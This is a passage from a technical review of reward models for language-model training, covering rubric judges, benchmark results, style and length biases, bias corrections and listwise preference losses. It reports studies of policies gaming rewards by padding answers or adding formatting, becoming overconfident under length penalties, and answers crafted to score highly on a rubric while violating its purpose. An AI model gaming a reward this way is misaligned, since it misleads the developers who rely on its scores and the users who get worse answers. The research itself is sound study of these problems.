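A general language model can also act as the reward model. Developers give it a *rubric*, a written list of criteria, and it scores each one. To add a dimension, they write a new description instead of collecting thousands of ratings. They can also ask the model to judge each criterion separately, which roughly halved the leftover correlation between scores in Sunkavalli's essay experiment. Otherwise, according to the review *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), models used as judges tend to weight some criteria more heavily than others and to interpret the criteria in their own way.

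Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found another case in which written reasons did not help. Their model trained to explain its choice before naming the better of two answers reached 88.1% on RewardBench, while one that only named the better answer reached 90.0%. They had only about 6,600 training examples for this experiment, so a larger dataset might give a different result.

In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) examined whether the criteria in a rubric measure different things. They had a language model extract criteria from human and AI preference data, then compared their rubrics with those from five other methods. From the scores on UltraFeedback, they estimated how many independent directions each rubric covered. Their own 20 criteria covered about 15, and the 20 from another method, Auto-Rubric, covered 10. These counts may be too high, because random scoring errors also make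 criteria look independent.

When Roy and colleagues kept only the criteria on which preferred answers usually scored higher, the judges' accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 65.0% to 68.6%, but the number of independent directions fell from 15 to 11. Choosing a rubric to predict an overall choice may therefore lose the differences that separate criteria are meant to capture.

They also tested whether high-scoring answers satisfy the criterion. One model wrote answers designed to score well while violating the criterion's purpose, a judge scored them, and another model checked for violations without seeing the scores. In 46.4% of attempts, the answer scored at least 7 out of 10 and the checker confirmed a violation. Rewriting the criteria, for example by capping the score, reduced this to 36.0% and barely lowered agreement between judges. People confirmed only 73% of the violations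 they reviewed, so the true rates for these attacks may be lower.

Agreement between judges was a poor indicator of how well a rubric blocked attacks, since judges can all make the same mistake. The rubric with the highest agreement let 33.0% of the attacks through, while Auto-Rubric, with the lowest agreement, let through 29.7%.

Chen and colleagues applied their two-part check to seven AI judges, which had to decide whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence. In one example, a method "may improve performance in this basin". Changing "this basin" to "all basins" widens the claim, and replacing "may improve" with "substantially and consistently improves" makes it more confident. Human annotators confirmed which edits changed the correct verdict.

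With the cutoffs set so that harmless edits rarely changed a verdict, $S$ was 0.945 and $R$ was only 0.319, so the judges missed about two-thirds of the edits that should have mattered. A looser cutoff would have caught more of them but also produced more false alarms. All seven judges were worse at noticing increased confidence than increased scope. This is a concern for honesty scores, which should reflect the loss of a justified "may", although Chen and colleagues did not test UltraFeedback's honesty instructions.

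Scores on the same criterion also depend on how developers set up the judge. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten reasoning models as judges on tasks that included deciding whether answers were accurate. More detailed instructions reduced leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and changing the model shifted it by up to 56.1 points, while accuracy usually changed little. A threshold such as "keep answers with at least 4 for honesty" can therefore select different answers with different judges.

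Small score differences may be meaningless even when the setup stays the same. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) estimates that benchmarks scoring answers one at a time can't reliably detect differences smaller than 0.41 to 1.24 points on a scale from 0 to 5. The typical improvement researchers report is 0.28 points.

### Which reward models do best now?

The strongest public reward models in recent comparisons output a single score. The table gives a selection of Wang, He and colleagues' results from September 2026. The last column averages all five of their benchmarks:

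| Model | Type of output | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | One score | 78.2% | 82.6% | 73.4% | 76.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Written judgement | 64.7% | 74.5% | 64.8% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | One score | 76.7% | 72.2% | 65.8% | 67.8% |
| DRM-Multi-8B | 19 scores, averaged | 65.6% | 68.8% | 58.6% | 66.2% |
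| DRM-Pref-8B | One score | 65.7% | 68.1% | 57.1% | 65.8% |
| FsfairX | One score | 62.9% | 71.7% | 56.6% | 64.3% |
| ArmoRM | 19 scores, gated | 66.5% | 67.7% | 53.2% | 62.3% |

*FastGuide* (2026) describes RM-Bench as testing whether a model puts substance ahead of style, and JudgeBench as testing whether it can tell correct answers from plausible wrong ones. RewardBench 2 covers factuality, precise instructions, math and safety, among other things. All three check the final choice between answers, so a model can do well on them without producing a valid score for any single dimension.

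Skywork's lead could come from its training data, which differed from the others', rather than from its use of a single score. The two DRM models are more comparable because they share a backbone and almost the same architecture. They are still not a clean test, since DRM-Multi was trained on about 569,000 rated examples and DRM-Pref on 273,000 preference pairs. But their averages differ by only 0.4 points, so there is no sign of a large gain from predicting the attributes separately.

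*CLM-as-a-Judge* (October 2026), another comparison, also ranks a Skywork model first. Skywork-Reward-V2-8B scored 87.6% on RewardBench 2, 92.3% on RM-Bench and 76.4% on JudgeBench. Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model that writes out its judgements, scored 73.2%, 72.6% and 61.5%. Neither comparison includes the leading general-purpose models of late 2026. In Wen and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Flash already ranked answers to complicated instructions much more accurately than the best Skywork model, so which model ranks first depends on the task as well as the model's design.

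## How much do reward models reward style, and can that be corrected?

Anthropic's reward model scored a polished, false reply about the Electoral College above a short, honest one. The replies differed in length, tone and accuracy, so we can't tell from this example how much of the score came from style. To measure that, researchers need to vary style and content separately. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that much recent work relies on.

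### Nine comparisons for each prompt

RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts on chat, code, math and safety, each with a right answer and a wrong one. For math and code, the researchers sampled GPT-4o repeatedly and kept one answer that passed an automatic check and one that failed. For chat, they had GPT-4o insert factual errors into its own correct answers, and people checked the results. In most pairs, the same model wrote both answers, so a reward model can't pick the right one by recognizing a stronger model's style.

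GPT-4o then produced three versions of every answer: a short summary, a detailed answer in plain text, and a detailed answer with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text. For the right answers in chat, these average 40, 351 and 423 tokens (words or pieces of words). Pairing each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons:

| | Wrong answer is short | Wrong answer is detailed | Wrong answer is formatted |
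|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer is short | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Right answer is detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Right answer is formatted | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In the hard cells, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. A reward model that ignored style would score the same in all nine cells, while one that always chose the more elaborate answer would score 100% in the easy cells and 0% in the hard ones. Because the underlying answers are the same in every cell, a gap between easy and hard scores must come from the rewriting.

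The rewriting changes content as well as style, though. A 40-token summary of a 351-token answer loses explanation as well as padding, and a short math answer may lose its working. Some of the gap may therefore reflect a reasonable preference for complete answers, although in the hard cells the more complete answer is still wrong.

In an example from Liu, Yao and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct sentence describing Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. The wrong sentence scored 4.66 when it also ended with a remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics.

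### How well do reward models do?

The 2024 results were poor. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best average, but it was right less than half the time in the hard cells:

| Model, 2024 results | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |

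SOLAR did better on the hard cells than on the easy ones, which suggests that it had the opposite bias, against elaborate answers. A high score on the hard cells is therefore a good sign only if the score on the easy cells is also high.

The best models have improved a lot since then. Skywork-Reward-V2-8B averaged 92.3% in the October 2026 comparison cited above. The average weights the three difficulty levels equally, so its hard score must be at least 76.9%, even if it scored 100% on the other two. Its developers selected 26 million training pairs from a pool of 40 million, a scale few other groups can match.

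Many other public reward models still have the problem. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested five in *BIASREDUCER* and found hard scores between 44.6% and 60.0%. Size alone doesn't solve it. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) found that INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a much larger model, scored 92.8% in the easy cells and 52.4% in the hard ones.

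RM-Bench also tests whether scoring correctness and style separately corrects the bias toward style. Nemotron-340B-Reward gives each answer a correctness score and a verbosity score. If the two were independent, the correctness scores would separate right answers from wrong ones at every length. Liu, Yao and colleagues found a clear separation only for safety prompts. For math and code, the correctness scores of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

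### How easily a reward model learns to favor a format

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested style features other than length, such as bold text. For each feature, reward models and AI judges compared 200 answers that contained it with the same answers after it was removed. A judge that ignored the feature would choose the version containing it about 50% of the time.

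| Judge or reward model | Bold | List | Emoji | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 75.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% |

ArmoRM was close to neutral on lists and emojis, but it chose the bold version almost every time. Its verbosity correction, described in the last section, can't fix the bias toward bold text, because bolding hardly changes an answer's length. FsfairX favored bold text and penalized emojis, so a general instruction to reward style less would not fix both biases.

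Zhang and colleagues then tested how much training data it takes to create such a preference. They removed every example containing a list from a set of UltraFeedback pairs and trained a reward model on the rest. It chose the version with a list 51% of the time. Next, they added pairs in which the preferred answer had a list and the rejected one was the same answer without it. Adding pairs equal to 0.14% of the data raised the figure to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. With 200 test pairs, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so the rise is far too large to be chance.

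The original data contained about 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is around 500. These pairs probably had such a large effect because no others contradicted them. Zhang and colleagues had removed all the other lists, and the two answers in each added pair differed only in the list. In ordinary data, lists appear in both good and bad answers, so 500 such pairs might matter less. But the experiment shows that a feature that is rare in a dataset can still strongly affect the scores.

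Preference training can then pass the bias on to the language model. Zhang and colleagues used their reward models to label new answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and trained that model on the labels with DPO. It already used a lot of bold text and lists, and it used more after training, even when the labels came from the reward model trained on no examples of either. They argue that a model can raise its score more easily by adding formatting than by writing better content.

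The preference for longer answers looks weaker in UltraFeedback than in other sources. In the binarized version, preferred answers were on average 13% longer than rejected ones, compared with 20% in human votes on Chatbot Arena, where users compare anonymous models, and 36% in GPT-4's verdicts on AlpacaEval. Zhang and colleagues suggest that scoring four separate aspects kept GPT-4's ratings focused on content. The answers also came from different models in each case, which could explain some of the difference.

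### Where people and reward models disagree

A reward model that favors lists is wrong only if people don't want them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) therefore compared reward models' preferences with people's on the same edited answers. It studied length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and excessive agreement with the user. A language model rewrote each answer to increase one of these features, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites with each other, rather than comparing one with the original, keeps side effects of rewriting from influencing the result.

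For each of the five features, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers. On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of cases. Some of this must be noise in the human votes, since people often disagree about which answer is better, but noise can't easily explain the direction of the disagreement. People slightly favored answers with less of a feature (the correlation between having more of it and winning was −0.12), while a strong reward model tended to score answers with more of it higher (+0.36).

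The edits did not always isolate length. In one of the paper's examples, the longer version of a sentence about exercise also mentions jogging, cycling and 30 minutes a day. A reader could reasonably prefer it for that added information.

The results differed greatly between features, and the differences suggest when a correction is justified. People liked lists, so although the reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, their choices differed from people's in only about 15% of cases. Training a reward model to be neutral about lists would make it a worse guide to what people want.

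Jargon is a better example of something reward models overvalue. The four reward models' preferences about jargon differed from people's in more than half of cases. All four models were trained on the same public preference dataset. In a sample of that dataset, when only one of two answers contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. The reward models seem to have turned this slight imbalance into a strong preference, which people did not share when answers differed only in jargon.

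Longer answers tend to be better because they have room for more facts, so a reward model can learn to reward length instead of facts. Length stops being a good guide to quality when someone pads an answer, or when a policy learns to do so during training.

### Do people want longer answers?

In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to four models without knowing which was which. Each person wrote an opening message, saw every model's reply and picked a favorite. Every additional 100 characters in a reply multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. If four replies would otherwise each have a 25% chance, an extra 100 characters in one would raise its chance to about 34%.

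The researchers also had an AI grader rate the conversations from 1 to 10 on four traits. Specificity, meaning concrete content tailored to the user instead of generic remarks, had the largest effect on people's ratings. With length and the other traits held constant, each extra point for specificity went with a rise of 4.9 points in those ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100. Flattery and friendliness also raised ratings.

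People therefore seem to value what longer answers often contain. That doesn't fully explain the preference for length, because longer conversations were still more likely to be ranked first when the analysis included specificity and the other traits. But people may talk longer to a model they like, so the preference could be causing the length.

The replies in PRISM-X were also very short, with the untuned model's first replies averaging 306 characters, or about 50 words. At that length another sentence may well add something useful, so the result doesn't show that people prefer a 700-word answer to a 600-word one. Kirk and colleagues also did not vary length at random, so longer replies may have been better in ways the four traits didn't cover.

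These findings make it hard to define what a correction should aim for. A perfect reward model's scores would be unrelated to length if length had no value, but if people sometimes want more detail, forcing the relationship between score and length to zero removes part of what they want.

### Subtracting length from the score

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount for each character or token:

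$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\alpha\,\ell(y),$$

where $\ell(y)$ is the answer's length and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. Shinoda and colleagues used $\alpha=0.001$ per character, so an answer that is 1,000 characters longer than another must earn one more point to tie with it.

They compared this with a more flexible method, length calibration. It estimates the typical reward for answers of about the same length and subtracts that instead. The table shows both methods' effects on RM-Bench for two reward models:

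| Reward model and correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| FsfairX, length calibration | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| GRM-gemma2-2B | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM-gemma2-2B, length penalty | 84.0% | 71.6% | 51.3% | 68.9% |
| GRM-gemma2-2B, length calibration | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% | 68.9% |

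The penalty reduced the bias in both models and slightly raised average accuracy. Calibration removed almost all of the bias in GRM, making its three scores nearly equal. It overcorrected FsfairX, which then favored short, plain answers, although the gap between its easy and hard scores was only about half as large as before. This change isn't visible in FsfairX's average accuracy, which was 71.3% both before and after calibration.

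Models trained on the corrected scores show a similar trade-off. Shinoda and colleagues used FsfairX to label training pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Adding the length penalty shortened the trained model's answers from 2,368 to 1,881 characters and lowered its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 49.7% to 46.9%. Its length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers, rose from 37.8% to 44.0%. Whether the penalty helped depends on how much of that preference one considers a mistake.

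Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found another weakness in calibration. It reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 in absolute terms across all the answers to a set of AlpacaEval prompts. But training and selection compare answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the four strongest of the five reward models now tended to score shorter answers higher. In three of those four, the new bias was larger than the old one.

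### Giving length an output of its own

Instead of correcting the score afterward, developers can keep length out of it during training. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave a reward model two outputs, one for quality, $r_Q$, and one for length, $r_L$. During training, their sum has to predict which answer the raters preferred:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}=-\log\sigma\big(r_Q(y_w)+r_L(y_w)-r_Q(y_l)-r_L(y_l)\big).$$

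A second loss divides the work between them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{length}}=\big|\rho(r_Q,\ell)\big|-\rho(r_L,\ell),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation calculated over each batch of training examples. This loss is lowest, at −1, when the length output follows length perfectly and the quality output is unrelated to it. If raters chose some answers just for being long, the length output can account for those choices, and the quality output doesn't have to. Developers then discard the length output and train the policy on $r_Q$ alone.

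The HelpSteer2 reward models also have a separate verbosity output, but they are trained without this second loss, so nothing penalizes their helpfulness output for rewarding length.

In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) compared ODIN with a length penalty and with their own method. They suspected that the relationship between length and reward isn't a straight line, so they trained a small network to predict the reward from length alone. They alternated between training this network and training the reward model to make its scores uncorrelated with the network's predictions. The predicted reward rose steadily up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, so a fixed penalty per token would penalize long answers for extra tokens that hadn't raised their reward.

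They tested each method on Anthropic's preference data, in which the preferred answer was the longer one in 58% of pairs. These are the results for reward models based on Gemma2-9B:

| Method | All pairs | Preferred answer longer | Preferred answer shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Length penalty | 67.3% | 79.4% | 51.8% |
| ODIN | 67.8% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
| Curve fitting | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

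The corrections hardly changed overall accuracy, but the uncorrected model was worse than chance on pairs where people preferred the shorter answer. ODIN reduced the accuracy gap between these pairs and those where people preferred the longer answer from 33 points to 20, and curve fitting reduced it to less than 3. With Qwen2.5-7B, ODIN reduced the gap from 24 points to 19, and curve fitting reduced it to 8.

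Zhao, Cai and colleagues acknowledge that equal accuracy may not be the right goal, because people often prefer thorough explanations and sometimes ask for them. A correction that doesn't account for the prompt will treat a requested essay the same as an unrequested one.

### Changing the training pairs

If a reward model learns its biases from data, developers can also change the data. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reports that the longer answer is preferred in 56% to 63% of pairs across open preference datasets. Developers can delete the pairs that reinforce a bias, but Zhang and colleagues found that filtering for format removed a large part of the data and made the reward model weaker.

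Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added new pairs to the training data. They took pairs in which neither answer had much of a feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o rewrite only the rejected answer to include it. After further training on a mix of these and ordinary pairs, the reward models disagreed with people in 32.5% of cases, down from 39.4%. Their RewardBench scores were almost unchanged.

Most of the gain came from vagueness and jargon, where disagreement fell by 22.8 and 17.1 percentage points, compared with only 3.4 for length. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute these increases to overcorrection, because the original models had not overvalued either feature compared with people. The design makes overcorrection likely because the answer with the feature loses in every new pair, so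 the model learns to penalize the feature when it may only need to ignore it.

*Patterning in Practice* keeps the existing pairs and changes how much each one counts. Wang, Donoway and Murfet first trained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B, then estimated how increasing each training pair's weight would affect the model's errors in the easy, normal and hard cells of RM-Bench. They used these estimates to calculate weights that should reduce errors in the hard cells while increasing them in the easy ones, and retrained the model from scratch with those weights.

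Over five runs, the hard score rose by 14.2 points, from 42.4% to 56.6%, and the easy score fell by 14.0 points, from 87.6% to 73.6%. Average accuracy barely changed. The score on RewardBench 2 fell by 1.4 points. RewardBench 2 is the more independent test because the researchers used RM-Bench to choose the weights. A target that treated each subject separately raised the hard score by 10.2 points and lowered the easy score by only 5.6, but the RewardBench 2 score then fell by 4.3.

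The weights calculated for the 9-billion-parameter model also reduced the bias of Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, and they partly worked for a Llama model. Because each weight belongs to one training pair, side effects are also easier to trace. When accuracy collapsed on harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, the researchers traced most of the drop to a small group of pairs.

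### Editing a finished reward model

Retraining is expensive, so several recent methods change the reward model's internal calculation while it scores an answer. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) look for a direction in the model's internal representation that corresponds to length. They take correct answers to school math problems in a concise and a wordy version, average the final-layer representations of each group, and subtract one average from the other. The result, scaled to length one, is a direction $p$. They then remove it from the representation $h$ of every new answer before the model calculates the score:

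$$h'=h-(p^{\top}h)\,p.$$

On an older reward model, this correction cut the correlation between score and length from 0.611 to 0.067. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 across five reward models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the corrected models chose the best of 64 answers to math problems, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

Several of the newest reward models were instead biased against long answers. They were less likely to choose a correct answer over a wrong one when the correct answer was wordy than when it gave the same solution concisely. Fein and colleagues think the models' developers overcorrected for the preference for long answers. For these models, removing the length direction slightly raised the scores of long answers, as it should.

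Reward models also often chose a wrong answer stated directly over a correct one that began by admitting uncertainty. Using the same technique to remove the direction for uncertainty made this less common. This matters for any honesty score because a reward model that penalizes expressions of doubt will teach a policy to hide its doubt.

The correction did not work for every bias. Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models prefer the writing style of particular language models. For each of ten models, they measured how probable an answer was under that model compared with the others, then checked whether this relative probability correlated with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in magnitude, but some reached 0.2 to 0.4. Reward models therefore seem to respond to which model an answer resembles, as Cui and colleagues feared when they built UltraFeedback. Part of the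 effect may be legitimate, since answers typical of a better model may be better. Fein and colleagues class this bias among those too entangled with other information for a single direction to capture.

Shinoda and colleagues instead edit individual neurons whose activity varies with length, bold text, exclamation marks and two other features. They replace these neurons' values with typical ones, which changes fewer than 2% of the neurons. On RM-Bench, easy scores stayed within half a point of the original for both reward models, but the hard score rose by only 1.9 points for GRM and fell by 0.8 for FsfairX. The method avoided the usual trade-off between easy and hard scores mostly because its correction was very small.

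*BIASREDUCER*, from September 2026, chooses its corrections separately for each dataset. It learns directions for features such as length, confidence and flattery, along with a safe strength for each edit. Given a new set of answers, it ranks the features by how strongly they influence the scores and edits only the final layer, without needing labels for which answers are better. Combining several edits raised the average hard score of the five reward models from 52.5% to 60.8%, compared with 56.7% for retraining them with an established method. All three main benchmarks focus on bias, so they provide little evidence about cases where the more elaborate answer is better. However, the method limits how much each edit may reduce accuracy on ordinary preference pairs.

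### When one correction creates another problem

All these methods aim to make a reward model less sensitive to certain features. But training still pushes the policy toward whatever raises its reward, and if length no longer does, some other feature may. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*.

In one experiment, researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on UltraFeedback prompts, using a strong Skywork reward model and either no length penalty or one of two sizes of penalty. They repeated each setup four times. With the larger penalty, answers shrank from an average of 204 tokens to 170. But the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became a poorer guide to whether its answers were right. Accuracy fell from 56% to 41% on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, but did not change on multiple-choice questions.

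Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused both the rise in confidence and the drop in accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that cutting words discourages hedging, which reward models already tend to score low. The experiment doesn't show that the extra confidence itself made the answers less accurate, since a model trained to be brief may also leave out steps that would have helped it recall a fact.

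A standard benchmark would not have caught the problem. Benchmarks score a fixed set of answers, but the trained policy writes new ones, which depend partly on the reference model it started from. Lamparth and colleagues prove that adding more scores on the fixed set can't solve this. They construct four cases with the same corrected reward model and identical benchmark results, differing only in the reference model. The correction works in the first case, improves the answers overall but increases a different bias in the second, increases a different bias without any improvement in the third, and makes the answers worse in the fourth. Even a benchmark that included every answer's true quality would give the same results in all four.

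The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections and found that too little was reported about any of them to rule out substitution. For twelve, researchers measured an improvement in the resulting answers but did not check whether other unwanted features had increased. With five, answers got worse in at least one setting, and for two of these the decline appeared in tests that Lamparth and colleagues ran. One of those two, the method from *One Bias After Another*, still improved results for four of five reward models.

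Developers can test each correction on answers produced using the corrected reward model. They can do a short training run with it or have it pick the best of many answers, using at least two different starting models. They should then report changes in length, confidence and flattery along with accuracy.

Newer methods meet part of this standard. Liu, Miao and colleagues corrected several features at once and used an edited reward model to train two small language models. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the resulting answers less wordy, less flattering and about equal in quality. But those ratings did not cover confidence, the feature that increased in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment. Such a test can rule out substitution only for the features it measures, so each new correction needs a check for side effects that earlier tests did not measure.

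## What does training on ranked lists add to training on pairs?

DPO trains on only two of UltraFeedback's four scored answers at a time. Suppose answers A, B, C and D have average scores of 5, 4.75, 3 and 1. Developers usually pair A with one of the others at random. If they draw D, the policy learns nothing from B or C. It also can't learn how far apart A and D were, because the loss would be the same if D had scored 4.5.

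*Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) describes two common ways of reducing ranked lists to pairs. OpenAI's InstructGPT team had labelers rank several answers to each prompt, then turned each ranking into every possible pair. Many academic studies keep only the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Using all six pairs from four answers preserves their order but loses the size of the gaps between their scores. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) points out that methods that use only the order treat scores of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 the same as scores of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49.

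### How the listwise losses work

Most of the losses below use the implicit score from DPO, $s_i=\beta\log\rho(y_i)$, which is zero at the start of training.

The *Plackett–Luce model* extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best of all the answers, then the best of those left, and so on. If $y_{(k)}$ is the answer in place $k$, the probability of the whole ranking is

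$$P\big(y_{(1)}\succ\cdots\succ y_{(K)}\big)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{s_{(k)}}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{s_{(j)}}}.$$

Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability. With two answers, this is the DPO loss. Tang and Feng also use a version that stops after the first few choices, which is useful when a rater is sure of the best answers but not of the order of the rest.

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, use the scores themselves. Their method, InfoNCA, turns the scores $r_i$ into target probabilities $p_i$ and trains the policy's own distribution over the list, $q_i$, to match them:

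$$p_i=\frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}},\qquad q_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},\qquad \mathcal{L}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i\log q_i.$$

This is a *listwise cross-entropy*. $\alpha$ controls how much differences in scores affect the targets. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the best answer's target approaches 100%, and with two answers the loss again becomes DPO.

The table shows the first training step for the four answers above, with $\alpha=1$. The loss raises an answer's implicit score if its number is positive and lowers it if the number is negative.

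| Answer | Score | DPO on A and D | Plackett–Luce | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +0.50 | +0.75 | +0.27 |
| B | 4.75 | 0 | +0.42 | +0.15 |
| C | 3 | 0 | −0.08 | −0.18 |
| D | 1 | −0.50 | −1.08 | −0.24 |

The Plackett–Luce figures come from the series of choices. A starts with a 25% chance of winning the first round, so the loss pushes it up by $1-0.25=0.75$. B loses the first round, where its chance was 1/4, and wins the second, where its chance was 1/3, for a total of $-0.25+0.67=0.42$. D loses three rounds and gets the strongest push, which is downward. The cross-entropy figures are $p_i-q_i$, where the targets $p_i$ are 0.52, 0.40, 0.07 and 0.01, and every $q_i$ starts at 0.25.

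If B, C and D had scored 2, 1.75 and 1.5 instead, the order would be the same, so the Plackett–Luce column wouldn't change. B would still get a push of +0.42 for beating two poor answers. Its cross-entropy push would become −0.21, because its score would be much closer to those of the poor answers than to A's.

The losses also differ in whether they set a finite target for the gaps between scores. Cross-entropy is minimized when $q_i=p_i$, which with $\alpha=1$ leaves the implicit scores of A and B 0.25 apart. The Plackett–Luce loss keeps falling as the gaps widen, even if the 0.25-point difference between A and B was noise in GPT-4's scoring. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026), a paper on image models, notes that pairwise losses also lack a finite target. But cross-entropy relies on the sizes of the scores, so a poorly calibrated scorer does more damage.

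### Losses that give the top of the list more weight

If only the best answer matters in practice, confusing A with D is a worse mistake than confusing C with D. Search engines face the same problem, and a standard measure of their rankings is *normalized discounted cumulative gain*, or NDCG. With scores $\psi_i$ rescaled to run from 0 to 1,

$$\text{NDCG}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{2^{\psi_i}-1}{\log_2(1+\text{position}_i)},$$

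where $N$ is the value of the sum for the ideal order. A perfect ranking gets 1. In the example, swapping A and B lowers it to 0.98, while swapping A and D lowers it to 0.68.

Liu and colleagues use this idea to weight pairs. Their loss, LiPO-λ, is

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{\psi_i>\psi_j}\Delta_{ij}\,\log\!\big(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\big),$$

where $\Delta_{ij}$ is the change in the sum above if answers $i$ and $j$ traded places in the policy's current ranking. Without $\Delta_{ij}$, the formula is DPO applied to every pair. If the policy already has the four answers in the right order, the pair A–D has a weight of 0.57, and A–B and C–D have about 0.03 each.

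*Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and Yu, 2024) introduces DRPO, which trains on NDCG directly. NDCG depends on the answers' positions in the ranking, which jump when two scores cross, so it gives no gradient to follow. DRPO therefore sorts the answers by repeatedly comparing neighbors and partially swapping them, with a more complete swap when their scores are further apart. It also replaces the implicit score with the policy's average log probability per token, and adds a margin so that a better answer must outscore a worse one by more when they are further apart in the ranking.

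Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, drop the full ranking. Their method, MPO, puts answers that score above the prompt's average in an accepted set $Y^+$ and the others in a rejected set, then contrasts the two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}}=-\log\frac{\sum_{i\in Y^+}e^{s_i}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{s_i}}.$$

The average in the example is 3.44, so MPO accepts A and B and rejects C and D. Its first step pushes each accepted answer up by 0.25 and each rejected answer down by the same amount. It never penalizes the policy for ranking B above A. A weighted version, W-MPO, gives more influence to answers far from the average.

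### Where do the gains come from?

A listwise method could beat DPO for three reasons. The policy may see more answers to each prompt, the graded scores may carry information that a winner and a loser don't, or the loss may make better use of the same information. Most experiments change at least two of these together. In *MPPO*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2024) added a direct test of pointwise, pairwise and listwise training on UltraFeedback. The table sets their results beside those for the other methods:

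| Experiment | One pair per prompt | All pairs | Plackett–Luce | Cross-entropy | Proposed method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: summaries, T5-large | not tested | 67.1% | 67.1% | 58.6% | 68.3% (LiPO-λ) |
| Liu and colleagues: dialogue, T5-large | not tested | 44.8% | 43.3% | 28.9% | 47.9% (LiPO-λ) |
| Zhou and colleagues: dialogue, Qwen1.5-0.5B | 28.3% | 33.9% | 35.7% | 26.8% | 42.8% (DRPO) |
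| Zhou and colleagues: dialogue, Qwen1.5-1.8B | 47.6% | 56.2% | 55.1% | 42.7% | 69.1% (DRPO) |
| Gupta and colleagues: UltraFeedback, Mistral-7B | 16.6% | 14.9% | not tested | 14.8% | 18.4% (MPO) |
| Gupta and colleagues: UltraFeedback, Llama-3-8B | 16.9% | 16.3% | not tested | 15.9% | 18.4% (MPO) |
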